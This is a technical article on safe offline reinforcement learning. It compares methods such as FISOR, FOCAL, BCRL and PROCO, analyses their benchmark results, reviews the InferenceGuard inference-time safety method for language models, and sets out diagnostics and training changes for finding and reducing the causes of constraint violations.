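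The same method can also get very different results in different papers. FISOR's training doesn't use the cost limit, so doubling the limit should halve its score. Wang and Zhang list FISOR with a limit of 10 instead of 5, yet its scores are higher than in the original paper by Zheng and colleagues, at 0.17 on Bullet and 0.38 on MetaDrive. Its cost per episode is about three times as high. On EasyDense, a driving task, the cost is 12.6 instead of about 1.25, which puts FISOR over the limit. Different training runs, settings or code versions could explain this. On the Bullet tasks, the two papers' results for FISOR differ by much more than FISOR and MoViL originally did.

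Keswani and colleagues compare FISOR and FOCAL on the same 26 tasks, two of which differ from those in the original FISOR paper. On Safety-Gymnasium, both average a normalized cost of 0.39, but FOCAL gets a higher reward (0.47 against 0.33). On MetaDrive, FOCAL's cost is 0.70 against FISOR's 0.25, and its reward is no better. One likely reason is that FISOR executes the candidate action it estimates to be safest, while FOCAL executes the one with the highest estimated reward among those that pass its safety check. FOCAL's training also omits the safety term in states that the critic classes as feasible, to keep the policy from becoming too cautious.

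FOCAL's training objective doesn't use the cost limit either, so whether a policy passes depends on the limit chosen for the test. If the limits were 20 percent lower, at least five of FOCAL's 26 passes would become failures. Its score of 0.94 on MediumMean, another driving task, would rise to about 1.18.

The type of policy network also affects whether a method stays within the cost limit. Zheng and colleagues replaced FISOR's diffusion policy, which can represent complicated distributions of actions, with a simpler Gaussian policy, which exceeded the limit on five of six Safety-Gymnasium tasks. On CarPush2, where a simulated car has to push an object, the normalized cost rose from 0.89 to 4.45. A good safety critic isn't enough if the policy can't reproduce the safe actions in the dataset.

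### Bad policies behind good averages

On CarGoal2, a navigation task, FOCAL has a mean score of 0.65 and a standard deviation of 1.10 over three training runs. The three scores add up to 1.95 and none can be negative, so a standard deviation this large is possible only if one run accounts for nearly all of the total. That run must have scored about 1.9, which is an average cost of 19 per episode against a limit of 10, and the other two scored close to 0. FOCAL passes the benchmark on this task, but an engineer who trained and deployed one policy could easily have ended up with one that exceeds the limit.

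The same reasoning works for less extreme cases. If three numbers have mean m and standard deviation s, the highest is at least m + s/√3, with equality when two tie for highest. FOCAL scores 0.91 ± 0.41 on CarButton2, so its worst run scored at least 0.91 + 0.41/√3, or about 1.15. By this test, FOCAL has four tasks that count as passes even though at least one of its three policies exceeded the limit on average. FISOR has two such tasks in the same table.

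BCRL's spreads are harder to interpret because the table doesn't define them. The PointButton1 result of 0.79 ± 2.10 shows that some values exceeded the limit. The 2.10 can't be the standard deviation of the averages from three training runs, because three nonnegative numbers with a mean of 0.79 can't have a standard deviation above 1.37. It could be the spread over the nine combinations of training run and cost limit, or over the 180 individual episodes.

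In both cases, the highest value must be more than six times the limit. If the spread covers nine combinations, one averaged more than six times its limit over 20 episodes, and the other eight averaged about a tenth of theirs. If it covers episodes, at least one episode exceeded six times the limit. The lowest limit that DSRL normally uses for this group of tasks is 20, so the highest cost was probably above 120.

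This doesn't contradict BCRL's theorem, because on PointButton1 Brahmanage and Kumar use the version for random environments, which bounds only the average cost. On MetaDrive they use the deterministic version, which bounds the discounted cost of every episode. The cost on HardMean, one of the nine driving tasks, is 0.84 ± 0.54, where 1 is the limit. Nine or more values between 0 and 1 with a mean of 0.84 can't have a standard deviation above about 0.39, so at least one episode must have exceeded the benchmark's limit. The theorem could still hold for that episode, because the benchmark doesn't discount costs.

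Brahmanage and Kumar also report a rate of unsafe encounters from a simulation of shipping in the Singapore Strait. The learned policy steers one ship, and the other ships follow paths recorded over about two years. A step counts as unsafe if the ship comes within 555 metres of another. In the most congested fifth of the scenarios, BCRL had a close-encounter rate of 26 percent, compared with 30 percent for the recorded human captains. If the rate is the share of episodes with a close encounter, about 74 percent of BCRL's episodes had no unsafe step.

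With BCRL, the ship reached its destination in 88 percent of episodes. With another method, CCAC (constraint-conditioned actor-critic), the ship had a close-encounter rate of only 11 percent but never reached its destination. Each method had three training runs, with 100 test episodes per run. The other ships replay recorded paths and can't give way to the learned policy as real ships might, so the rates at sea could be different.

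### An almost-sure guarantee for language models

*Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (Ji, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) reports a safety rate per response alongside a theorem on almost-sure safety. Its method, InferenceGuard, steers a language model while the model writes, without changing the model's weights, and is not a form of offline control. A separate model scores how harmful the text is.

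The method applies the budget tracking of Sauté RL to text. The state is the prompt plus everything written so far, and each action adds one token, which is a word or part of a word. The current state and the chosen token fully determine the next state, so the only randomness comes from sampling the tokens. The safety budget starts at 10, and each step's harm score counts as its cost. The almost-sure theorem relies on the same infinite penalty for running out of budget and the same assumption that an optimal policy with a finite expected cost exists.

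Ji and colleagues extend this result to a critic that takes the language model's internal activations as input instead of the text. They assume that these activations contain all the information needed to determine the costs and the next state. They also describe "almost surely" as "with a probability approaching one", which is weaker than the theorem's probability of exactly one.

InferenceGuard samples 128 possible continuations of 32 tokens each, keeps the best quarter and extends those, up to a total of 128 tokens. The critic has two outputs. One estimates the probability that the finished response will have budget left, and the other estimates how well it will do the task. If the first estimate is 0.5 or less, the continuation receives a large but finite penalty. To train the critic, Ji and colleagues sampled five responses per training prompt from the unmodified language model and scored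 them. The critic therefore predicts what will happen if the unmodified model finishes the response.

The tests used Alpaca-7B, which has no safety training, and Beaver-7B-v3, which does. Both have 7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The safety rate is the share of responses whose cumulative cost is at most 10, so it is a feasibility rate.

| Method | Alpaca-7B | Beaver-7B-v3 |
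|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 29.47% | 75.89% |
| Best of many responses, with budget tracking | 65.74% (500 samples) | 97.76% (200 samples) |
| InferenceGuard without the critic | 88.14% | 99.7% |
| InferenceGuard with the critic | 91.04% | 100% |

With the critic, the measured feasibility gap is about 9 percentage points on Alpaca and zero on Beaver. The test set has about 3,400 samples. If Ji and colleagues used all of them, the 95 percent upper bound on Beaver's violation rate is about 0.09 percent for prompts of this kind. The search takes 71 seconds per response on Alpaca, compared with 1.1 seconds for the unmodified model.

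The paper doesn't explain the gap on Alpaca, but the algorithm suggests several possible causes. The theorem describes an optimal policy under an infinite penalty, whereas InferenceGuard searches a limited sample with a finite penalty. If no continuation is acceptable, it samples a second set, avoiding the tokens it has already tried in each position. It has no standard refusal to fall back on, so it then continues with the candidates it has, even if none is within budget.

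Safe responses also seem to be very rare for some prompts. Sampling 500 complete responses from Alpaca and choosing the best produced a safety rate of 65.74 percent. If this procedure always picks a response within budget when there is one, none of the 500 responses was within budget for about a third of the prompts. InferenceGuard does better, probably because it can abandon a bad start after 32 tokens, but it still depends on the model to produce a safe continuation.

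Critic errors could also contribute, but even a perfect critic would accept some risky continuations, because one with an estimated 51 percent chance of staying within budget passes this part of the test. Still, the critic raised Alpaca's safety rate by about 3 percentage points, so it prevented more violations than it caused. The published rates don't show how much of the remaining gap comes from the critic and how much from the limited search.

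The same experiments show that average cost can be a misleading measure of constraint satisfaction. On Alpaca, choosing the best of 500 responses with a fixed penalty on harm gave an average cost of −1.27, lower than InferenceGuard's −1.01. Yet only 52.17 percent of the chosen responses stayed within budget, compared with 91.04 percent for InferenceGuard.

The negative averages also raise a problem with the guarantee, because the theory assumes that costs are never negative. If negative scores count towards the budget, harmless text can offset the cost of harmful text, so a response could exceed its budget halfway through and still finish within it.

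The safety rates also depend on the model that scores harm, because Ji and colleagues use the same one to train the critic, guide the search and evaluate the results. If that model underestimates the harm in a response, the response can pass both the search and the final test. A high safety rate doesn't mean that the responses are useful. Another method, ARGS, reached 98.4 percent on Beaver when guided by the harm scores alone, but its average helpfulness reward was 0.01, compared with 10.27 for InferenceGuard, and its sample responses are barely coherent.

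## Find out what causes the gap

When a policy breaks its constraint in 3 percent of its episodes, an inaccurate cost critic is one of at least six possible causes. It is the most obvious one, because the theorems assume an exact critic, but improving the critic may not fix the others. Most of the tests below need a simulator that can save a state and restart from it.

### Causes other than the critic

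The easiest check is to compare the failures with the exact wording of the theorem. Suppose an episode has a cost of 1 at each step from 100 to 114, and the limit is 10. Its total cost is 15, so it fails. But with γ = 0.99, its discounted cost is only about 5.1, so a theorem that bounds the discounted cost of every episode still holds. Rescoring all the failed episodes this way shows how many are consistent with the theorem. If the theorem bounds only the expected cost, an average cost within the limit suggests that the theorem holds even though some episodes exceed the limit.

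The program that runs the policy may also differ from the one in the theorem. BCRL's theorems calculate each budget from the previous one. To run the policy on the benchmark, Brahmanage and Kumar instead recalculate it at every step as

b = (d − C) / (H − t) × (1 − γᴴ⁻ᵗ) / (1 − γ),

where C is the cost so far and H is the maximum length of the episode. This spreads the remaining allowance evenly over the remaining steps and converts it to a discounted sum. With 20 units of cost and 1,000 steps left, b is about 2. The formula is a reasonable way to handle an undiscounted limit, but BCRL's theorems don't cover it. Running the same policy with the theorem's own budget rule would show whether the substitution matters.

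You can test whether a failed episode began outside the feasible region by restarting from its first state and searching for a sequence of actions that stays within budget. Either a planner or a controller trained only to minimize cost can do the search. In a deterministic simulator, finding one such sequence proves that the start was feasible. A failed search doesn't prove that the start was infeasible, but it probably was if several different controllers all fail from it.

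Excluding starting states that are already unsafe does not remove this cause. In *Safe Score Matching*, Li, Kim and Herbert (2026) tested a simulated quadrotor from 500 starting states that all met the safety condition, which includes being above the ground. A quadrotor just above the ground and falling fast also meets this condition, but no controller can keep it from crashing.

Failures caused by randomness that no policy can avoid disappear when the tester switches the noise off, but so do failures caused by a policy that takes needless risks. To tell them apart, the tester also has to run the safest available controller many times from the same start, with new noise each time. If that controller still fails in 1 percent of runs, the unavoidable rate is probably no higher than that, and it could be lower if a better controller exists. In a small model, the tester can compute the exact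 minimum with the recursion for the violation probability F, using the lowest value over all next actions instead of the value for the action the policy would choose.

An almost-sure constraint is infeasible from any start where every policy has some chance of failing. Separating these starts from hopeless ones is still useful because the remedies differ. A hopeless start requires different starting conditions, while a 1 percent risk may require replacing the almost-sure constraint with a chance constraint.

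A policy may also fail to follow its critic. Recording the critic's estimates for each executed action and for a set of alternatives shows whether the policy took an action the critic rejected when an accepted one was available. Li and colleagues report an extreme case from online learning. An older method called RAC multiplies its safety term by a learned weight, which fell to about zero in two of five training runs on a simulated running task. Those two policies broke the speed limit at almost every step. They account for nearly all of RAC's average cost of 392 per episode, and a more accurate critic would hardly have helped them.

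One can measure the effect by keeping the critic fixed and changing only how the policy is derived from it. Park, Frans and colleagues (2024), in *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?*, ran this kind of experiment for reward, varying the amount of data for the value function and the policy separately. How they derived the policy often mattered more than how they learned the values. In 15 of 16 settings, following the critic's gradient while staying close to logged actions did at least as well as advantage-weighted regression, which FISOR and BCRL both use. On one simulated running task, with the same method of value learning, following the gradient scored 131 and advantage-weighted regression scored 78.

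*Decoupling Policy Extraction for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) divides the process further by separately controlling the model that proposes actions, the critic, the rule that selects a proposal and the number of proposals. A safety version of this test would show whether a violation occurred because the model proposed no safe action or because the rule didn't select one. Both papers study reward, so they don't show how often such faults cause violations. FOCAL suits a safety version because Keswani and colleagues train its critics separately from its policy, so the policy can be changed without changing the critics.

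Following a critic more closely doesn't always make a policy safer. Wang and Zhang tested a version of MoViL that always executes the candidate action with the lowest predicted cost. This version had a lower average cost than the unfiltered policy but a higher one than the full method, which uses those predictions only when the policy's own action fails the safety check.

The last of the five causes is a difference between the deployed environment and the one in the log. The best test is to run the old behaviour policy in the new environment from similar starting states. Suppose it exceeded the budget in 2 percent of logged episodes and now does so in 6 percent, over enough episodes to rule out chance. The environment has then probably changed, since the test uses no learned critic or policy that could explain the increase. If the behaviour policy isn't available, the tester can repeat logged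 actions from logged states and compare the outcomes.

A policy can also reach unfamiliar states even when the environment hasn't changed. Park and colleagues found this to be a major obstacle to good performance. In that case, repeating a logged action in the same state still leads to the logged outcome, but the failed episodes pass through states far from any in the log. The fault is in how the critic or the policy generalizes.

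### Four diagnostics for the critic

Solving a small version of the task exactly gives you a true critic to compare with the learned one. You can reduce the task to few enough states to solve exactly, such as a coarse grid of positions and speeds with known transition probabilities, and compute the exact values. You can then generate a log from this small task, train the usual critic on it, and run the complete method once with each critic, using the same starting states and noise. If the critic shapes the policy's training, the policy needs retraining for each critic.

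The drop in failures after the swap measures the effect of learning error. For a worst-violation critic, it helps to swap in the exact discounted values first and then the exact undiscounted ones. The second drop then measures the effect of discounting. Any failures that remain have another cause. Wang and Zhang check the critic in the same way when they compare learned safe sets with a numerical solution, but they don't count the failures that its errors cause. The main weakness of the swap is that a log can cover a small task much better than a large one, so an error that matters in the real task may not appear in the small one.

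You can plot predicted against realised future cost without a simulator by keeping some whole episodes out of the training data. For each step in those episodes, you record the critic's prediction for the logged action and the discounted cost that followed. You then group the steps by predicted cost and plot each group's average realised cost. Steps near a time limit are misleading because the recording stops before all their future costs have occurred. With γ = 0.99 and steady costs, leaving the last 300 steps of each episode out of the plot limits the missing part to about 5 percent of the discounted cost.

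The plot is easy to misread because most safety critics estimate the lowest cost that any policy could achieve, whereas the log contains the costs of the behaviour policy. A perfect critic should therefore predict less than the realised cost on average. A critic that predicts more is overestimating, but a lower prediction may mean either that the critic is underestimating or that the behaviour policy incurred more cost than necessary.

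You can tell these apart with the same check as for the event critic, by training a second critic to predict the behaviour policy's own future cost. If its predictions are also too low, the network or the training procedure is probably causing the underestimate. MoViL's cost critic already predicts this cost, so the plot can test it directly. Like the earlier check, the plot covers only actions in the log.

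The false-safe rate tests the critic on states that the learned policy visits. Li and colleagues define it as the share of states classed as safe from which an episode goes on to break the constraint. They also report coverage, which they define as the share of all tested states that the method classes as safe. A critic can lower its false-safe rate just by classing fewer states as safe, but its coverage would then fall too.

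You can compute the rate by sampling states from episodes of the learned policy, recording the critic's estimates, and restarting the simulator from every accepted state. You can then group the results by how far each estimate is from the threshold. If the critic's error is at most ε and the threshold is 0, every wrongly accepted state (a false-safe error) has an estimate between −ε and 0. False-safe errors with estimates far below the threshold are therefore evidence of large errors in the critic.

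Suppose the critic accepts 1,000 states, and 28 of them lead to a violation. If 24 of the 28 are among the 200 states with estimates between −0.1 and 0, the false-safe rate is 12 percent in that band and 0.5 percent elsewhere, so most of the errors could be small. If the 28 were spread evenly over all estimates, the critic would be rating some dangerous states as clearly safe.

Li and colleagues label each state by running the method's own policy from it, so a violation counts as a critic error even if the state was feasible and the policy made a mistake later. Running the safest available controller from the same states separates critic errors from policy errors. In a deterministic simulator, if this controller stays within the constraint, the state was feasible and the critic classed it correctly.

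The fourth diagnostic is to trace each failed episode back to the last state that the critic called safe. Record the critic's estimate at every step and move backwards from the violation. The action taken in the last accepted state is usually informative:

- If the critic rejected the action but accepted an alternative, the policy didn't follow its critic.
- If the critic accepted the action but rejected the next state, its estimates are inconsistent in a deterministic environment. In a random one, the outcome may have been bad luck, so repeat the action 100 times with fresh noise to see how often it happens.
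- If the critic called every state safe until the violation, it missed the danger entirely.
- If it called no state safe, the start was infeasible or the critic is too cautious.

An episode can become hopeless, meaning that no policy could still keep it safe, at a different step from the last one the critic accepted. In a deterministic simulator, you can find that step by restarting the safest controller from halfway through the episode. If it succeeds, you try a later step, and if it fails, you try an earlier one. A hopeless episode stays hopeless, so each restart halves the range left to search, and about ten are enough for an episode of 1,000 steps. If the critic still accepted states after the episode became hopeless, it made a false-safe error, unless the controller failed where a better one would have succeeded.

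### Two experiments with BCRL

Brahmanage and Kumar, for example, solve a small grid world exactly. Each move goes in the intended direction with probability p, and otherwise in one of the other three directions. They vary p under two cost limits. When p is too low, the linear program for the best policy has no solution, so the noise alone makes the limit impossible to meet. Whenever the noise allowed it, BCRL kept the average cost within the limit.

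This comparison tests BCRL's budget rule but doesn't measure the errors that come from learning a critic from a log. For tasks with known transition probabilities, Brahmanage and Kumar compute the cost values exactly, also by linear programming. The main remaining approximation is rounding each budget to one of a fixed set of values. The paper doesn't report how many individual episodes exceeded the limit.

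Their other experiment does use learned critics. They stopped training the cost critic after 20, 50, 80 or 100 percent of its steps and measured the normalized cost of the resulting policy:

| Task | 20% | 50% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CarCircle1 | 2.79 | 1.22 | 1.72 | 0.50 |
| CarCircle2 | 2.49 | 3.36 | 1.03 | 0.53 |
| CarGoal1 | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.45 | 0.39 |
| CarGoal2 | 0.74 | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.49 |
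| HalfCheetahVelocity | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.77 | 0.63 |
| HopperVelocity | 1.09 | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.75 |

Brahmanage and Kumar conclude that a worse critic leads to slightly more violations but that "the effect is minor". That is fair for the last four tasks, where only HopperVelocity exceeds the limit, and only after 20 percent of training. It is not fair for the two circle tasks, where the cost at that point is about five times the final cost. Over all six tasks, the average cost falls from 1.40 after 20 percent of training to 0.55 at the end, and the number of tasks over the limit falls from three to zero.

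Chance is unlikely to explain the overall pattern, since all six tasks have their lowest cost with full training. If the length of training made no difference, the probability of this would be (1/4)⁶, or 1 in 4,096. The change on HalfCheetahVelocity is only 0.07, which could easily be noise, since the paper's main results for the same six tasks differ from the last column by up to 0.09. Some of the advantage of full training may also come from the other settings, which Brahmanage and Kumar presumably tuned with a fully trained critic.

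Stopping the critic's training early may raise the policy's cost because the critic hasn't yet learned how large future costs are. Its estimates start near 0 and rise as training passes costs back from later states to earlier ones. BCRL slows this rise by taking the critic's targets from a copy that moves only 0.5 percent of the way towards the current critic at each update. If a state has a steady future cost and the network fits its targets perfectly, then with γ = 0.99 the estimate after n updates is roughly 1 − exp(−n/20,000) times the true value. That is 63 percent of the true value after 20,000 of the 100,000 updates, 92 percent after 50,000 and 98 percent after 80,000. A critic stopped 20 percent of the way through training therefore probably underestimates cost badly. The rewards fit this explanation, because in five of the six tasks the policy got more reward with the least trained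 critic than with the fully trained one.

But this can't explain why the cost on CarCircle1 falls from 1.72 to 0.50 over the last fifth of training, when the estimates should barely change. Differences between training runs may account for much of that drop.

Stopping the critic's training early doesn't isolate the effect of its error, because BCRL trains the critic and the policy in the same loop. The critic's estimates set the range of budgets used to train the policy, so stopping early also changes the policy's training examples. The finished policy runs without the critic. The experiment therefore measures how a poor critic affects the policy's training, not how often a critic wrongly accepts an action during an episode. It also has no exact critic for comparison, so it can't show how much of the final cost comes from the error that remains after full training. A cleaner test would finish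 training the critic first, add a known error to a copy, and train one policy with each version.

Another experiment in the same paper shows that the cost can change greatly without a change to the cost critic. On BallRun, a task with a simple rolling robot, Brahmanage and Kumar raised the expectile of the reward critic from 0.5 to 0.6, which makes its estimates more optimistic. The normalized cost rose from 0.07 to 3.30, a larger change than any in the table above. An engineer who saw only the high cost might have looked for the fault in the cost critic.

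### An invented example with 30 failures

In this invented example, a warehouse robot exceeds its budget in 30 of 1,000 simulated episodes, so its feasibility rate is 97 percent. The theorem behind its policy bounds the discounted cost of each episode with probability one. The simulator includes a newly polished floor, which is more slippery than the floor in the training log. An engineer applies the following tests in order and assigns each failure to the first cause that fits.

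| Result of the test | Cause | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| The discounted cost is within the limit | The theorem doesn't cover the failure | 3 |
| The episode stays within budget on the old floor with the same noise | Changed environment | 2 |
| Every controller fails from the start, even without noise | Infeasible starting state | 4 |
| The safest controller fails about as often from the same start with fresh noise | Unavoidable randomness | 5 |
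| The policy took a rejected action when an accepted one was available | Policy doesn't follow its critic | 6 |
| The critic accepted an action after which no controller could stay within budget | Critic error | 10 |

The order in which the causes are tested affects how many failures are assigned to each. Suppose the critic also accepted an unsafe action in 3 of the 6 episodes assigned to the policy. Testing the critic first would then assign 13 failures to the critic and 3 to the policy. A perfect critic would therefore prevent at most 13 of the 30 failures, raising the feasibility rate to at most 98.3 percent. The 9 failures from infeasible starts and unavoidable randomness would remain under any policy, so the rate in these 1,000 episodes could not have exceeded 99.1 percent.

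The division is also uncertain because 30 failures are a small sample. The critic accounts for 10 of them, or a third, but the exact 95 percent confidence interval for its share runs from 17 to 53 percent. The engineer would need to collect more failures before concluding that the critic causes more of them than the policy does.

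## Reduce the error during training

If the critic causes a large share of the failures, an engineer can change how training treats actions missing from the log, how strongly it favors the best logged outcomes, which samples count most, or what the critic learns to predict. Most of these changes make the critic reject more actions, which usually lowers reward, and some have raised the violation rate on at least one task.

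### Pessimistic cost estimates

FISOR and FOCAL already use a simple form of pessimism, which is to train two cost critics and take the higher estimate. If each critic is equally likely to be too high or too low, and their errors are independent, the higher of two estimates is too low a quarter of the time, and the highest of four is too low one time in sixteen. But critics trained on the same log share much of their error. If two normally distributed errors have a correlation of 0.9, taking the higher estimate adds only 0.18 standard deviations on average, compared with 0.56 for independent errors. Two networks that continue the same trend beyond the logged steering angles will both be too low, and comparing them won't reveal the error.

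The alternative is to raise the estimates for unseen actions directly. Xu, Zhan and Zhu (2021), in *Constraints Penalized Q-learning for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, did this with a method called CPQ. Its cost critic minimizes

(average squared training error) − α × (average cost estimate for unseen actions).

The second term pushes up the estimates for unseen actions, while the squared error keeps the estimates for logged actions near their training targets. CPQ finds unseen actions with an autoencoder, a network trained to compress each logged action into a short code and reconstruct it. CPQ flags any action of the policy whose code is unusual, and raises α until the average estimate for flagged actions reaches 1.5 times the cost limit. The reward critic counts future reward as 0 whenever the next action's estimated cost is over the limit, so the policy gets no credit for future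 reward that depends on such an action.

The inflated cost estimates can spread to ordinary actions near the edge of the data. Xu and colleagues found that training worked poorly when they subtracted these estimates from the reward, so their method, CPQ, uses them only to decide whether an action meets the constraint. But CPQ can still be too cautious on some tasks and not cautious enough on others. In a later comparison by Wang and Zhang, it kept its average cost within the limit on all nine MetaDrive tasks, but its normalized reward was negative on every one, meaning it earned less reward than the lowest-reward episode in the log. On BallRun, its average cost was 13.67 times the limit.

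Tao, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Feasibility-Aware Pessimistic Estimation*, apply pessimism to generated examples as well. They score each logged step by the largest discounted cost that follows it within a fixed number of steps. With their discount factor of 0.95, a threshold of 0.5 and a cost of 1 per violation, a step counts as unsafe if a violation follows within 13 steps. An autoencoder generates new state-action pairs, and a classifier trained on the scores picks out the unsafe ones. To generate unfamiliar pairs, they give the autoencoder scores and costs outside the range of the log and keep the pairs it reconstructs badly.

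The cost critics' average estimate for these generated pairs must be above one threshold, and the reward critics' average must be below another. Tao and colleagues train four critics of each kind and report better safety than earlier methods on DSRL. But a limit on the average still allows false-safe errors. For example, if the average must be at least 10, the critics can estimate 11 for 90 percent of the pairs and 1 for the rest. Tao and colleagues prove that every generated pair reaches the threshold if the penalty is large enough, but their training rule raises the penalty only while the average is too low.

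The labels also reduce reward somewhat, because they mark a state as dangerous if the logged driver crashed soon afterwards, even if a better driver could have avoided the crash.

### How far to lean towards the best logged outcome

Like FISOR, BCRL uses an expectile to estimate the lowest achievable value. The expectile weights logged values above the estimate by τ and those below it by 1 − τ. At τ = 0.2, values below the estimate count four times as much as those above it. At τ = 0.4, they count 1.5 times as much, and at τ = 0.5 the estimate is the ordinary average.

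Suppose half of the logged actions in a state lead to a future cost of 0 and half to a cost of 10. The estimate V satisfies

(1 − τ) V = τ (10 − V),

so V = 10τ, which is 2 at a setting of 0.2 and 4 at 0.4. Both estimates are too high if the policy can choose the good actions, and too low if the difference is due to luck, which makes the expected cost 5. The best setting therefore varies between tasks and even between states of the same task.

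Brahmanage and Kumar tested how this setting affects the finished policy. Raising it from 0.2 to 0.4 should make the critic more cautious, and on HopperVelocity the normalized cost did fall, from 1.19 to 0.21. On BallRun, however, the normalized cost rose from 0.07 to 3.79. This may be because BCRL trains its policy only with budgets at least as large as the estimated cost of the logged action. Higher estimates remove the training examples with small budgets, so the policy must extrapolate from larger budgets when it has little budget left.

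Neither direction is safe on every task, so an engineer has to try several settings with the complete policy. Success on one task is only weak evidence that the same setting will work on the next.

The same choice arises for a worst-violation critic. With FISOR's ratio of nine to one, the critic rates a state as safe if at least about 74 percent of its logged values are safe. A ratio of four to one raises this threshold to 86 percent, which reduces reward. A ratio of 99 to one lowers it to 20 percent, which makes the critic more likely to rate a state as safe because of lucky outcomes rather than actions that reliably prevent violations.

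### More weight near the safety boundary

For classifying states, an error matters only if it changes the sign of the estimate, yet ordinary training gives the same weight to states far from any danger. Jiang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance*, instead weight each sample by

w(s) = 1 / ( |V(s)| + ε ),

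where V(s) is the current estimate of the worst future violation and ε is a small constant that keeps the weight finite. With ε = 0.01, a state with an estimate of 0.01 counts about 50 times as much as one with an estimate of 1.

They trained this critic on recordings of a production car. Five professional drivers made more than 300 emergency manoeuvres around an obstacle, and mirroring and shifting the recordings produced about 4.4 million samples. About 35 percent of the trajectories were collisions, far more than an ordinary driving log would contain.

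Jiang and colleagues then used the critic's output as the cost when training a steering policy in simulation. Across ten random seeds, the policy never hit the obstacle and always returned safely to its lane. A version whose cost was based only on the current state also avoided every collision, but it completed the manoeuvre only 70 percent of the time. This is evidence for looking ahead, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the weighting, because each alternative they tested either kept the weighted critic or removed it.

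The formula uses the critic's own estimate, so it gives very little weight to a dangerous state that the critic rates as clearly safe. Boundary weighting should therefore help when most wrongly accepted states have estimates just below the threshold. It could slow the correction of these states when their estimates are widely spread, as in the worse version of the restart test.

Large weights also make training noisier. If 5 percent of samples have a weight of 50 and the rest have a weight of 1, the weighted average is about as noisy as an unweighted average of 9 percent as many samples. That may not matter with 4.4 million samples, but it probably would with 10,000. Weighting doesn't systematically raise or lower estimates, so it should reduce reward less than pessimism does.

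### Synthetic violations from a learned model

Pessimism and weighting don't help much if the log contains no violations. For example, if an operator stops a robot whenever it is about to hit something, every recorded state is safe, including states from which the robot would have crashed a moment later. *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (Xue, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem with PROCO, a method that generates the missing violations in simulation.

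PROCO starts with a written description of the safety constraint. It asks a large language model to turn the description into a program that labels states as safe or unsafe, and to make the program stricter than the constraint. PROCO then checks that the program catches every one of up to 100 real unsafe samples. To check how strict the program is, PROCO also measures the share of the safe log it labels as unsafe, which must be reasonable. If the program fails either test, the language model gets the results and tries again.

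The log then trains several dynamics models, which predict the next state from the current state and action. Starting from logged states, PROCO runs the current policy in these models for a few steps, with some noise in the actions. It keeps only the simulated trajectories that contain a violation according to the program, and it relabels the real log with the same program. For each simulated step, the cost critic's target uses the worst next state that any of the models predicts:

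Qₕ(s, a) = (1 − γ) h(s) + γ max{ h(s), highest Vₕ(s′) over the models' predictions }.

This is FISOR's equation with a worst case taken over models. The policy and the reward critic still learn only from the real logged data, so the policy can't learn actions that seem to earn reward only because of errors in the simulated data.

Xue and colleagues prove that, for γ close enough to 1, every action in an infeasible state gets a positive value. They assume that a violation always follows within some fixed number of steps, and that the true next state is always among the models' predictions. The second assumption rarely holds exactly, so they derive another bound that allows for model error. If the violation comes after t steps, the value is at least

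(1 − γᵗ) h_min + γᵗ E[h] − γᵗ t K δ,

where h_min is the value of h in safe states, E[h] is its expected value after t steps, δ measures the models' error, and K converts that error into a change in h. Suppose h is −1 or 25, the violation is certain, K = 26, δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99. The bound is then 22.5 for t = 5 and 6.9 for t = 50, but −1.0 for t = 100, where it no longer guarantees that the critic detects the danger. A stricter program makes the simulated violation come sooner, which lowers t.

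To test PROCO, Xue and colleagues removed all unsafe data from the logs of 17 Safety-Gymnasium tasks, setting aside 100 unsafe samples per task to check the program. They added PROCO to three offline methods: FISOR, CAPS and LSPC. The cost limit was 10. Each arrow shows the change from the original method to the version with PROCO.

| Method | Average normalized cost | Average reward | Tasks within the limit |
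|---|---|---|---|
| FISOR | 10.70 → 0.60 | 0.50 → 0.14 | 0 → 15 |
| CAPS | 4.96 → 0.69 | 0.38 → 0.11 | 1 → 12 |
| LSPC | 6.99 → 1.44 | 0.38 → 0.19 | 2 → 8 |

The drop in reward is large, although much of the original reward came from policies that violated the constraint. Without PROCO, no method stayed within the limit on more than three tasks. CCAC, which relies on conservative cost estimates, had the highest average cost, at 12.55, so conservative estimates did not make up for a lack of unsafe examples. Even with PROCO, FISOR, whose target is zero cost, averaged about six units per episode.

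The gains depended on several parts of the method. Safety got much worse without the dynamics models, and it was also poor when the program was no stricter than the constraint or had not passed the checks. Longer simulations made the policy less safe on the navigation tasks, where the dynamics models were less accurate. Among the language models tested, OpenAI's o4-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro gave similar results and DeepSeek R1 gave worse ones, but newer models have since replaced all three.

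Xue and colleagues also prove that, for each logged state, adding PROCO either leaves the estimated violation at least as high as before or makes it positive. The extra data therefore can't make a logged state that looked unsafe look safe. The policy can still become less safe, because a critic that rejects nearly every state can also cause violations.

### A shrinking set of safe states

MoViL replaces the discounted value, which leaves only a thin margin for distant dangers, with a series of yes-or-no questions. It starts with K₀, the set of all states that are safe now. Each round keeps only the states from which some action is certain to lead back into the current set:

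Kₖ₊₁ = Kₖ ∩ { s : some action a has P(s′ is in Kₖ | s, a) = 1 }.

Kₖ therefore contains the states from which a policy can stay safe for at least the next k steps.

Suppose a robot is driving towards a wall at 3 cells per step. At each step it can reduce its speed by at most 1 and then moves at the new speed, so it needs 2 + 1 + 0 = 3 cells to stop. With one free cell ahead, it hits the wall on the next step, so the first round removes this state. With two free cells, it ends the first step next to the wall at a speed of 2 and hits the wall on the second, so the second round removes this state. With three free cells, it can stop in time, so no round removes this state.

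The convergence theorem states that the sets shrink to exactly the states from which some policy can stay safe forever with probability one. It assumes that K₀ includes its boundary, that the set of actions is closed and bounded, and that a small change in state or action changes the distribution of next states only slightly. In the proof, a state that survives every round has a set of suitable actions that shrinks from round to round but never becomes empty. Because these sets are closed and bounded, at least one action belongs to all of them. This action leads to another state that survives every round, so the policy can continue this way forever.

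The theorem doesn't specify how many rounds this takes. Wang and Zhang run between 20 and 100 rounds on the benchmark, and even a perfect version with 100 rounds would wrongly keep a state from which a violation is unavoidable but 300 steps away. With γ = 0.99 and h = 25 in unsafe states, an exact version of FISOR's discounted critic would classify that state correctly. MoViL's advantage is that a network can more reliably learn the dangers within its horizon.

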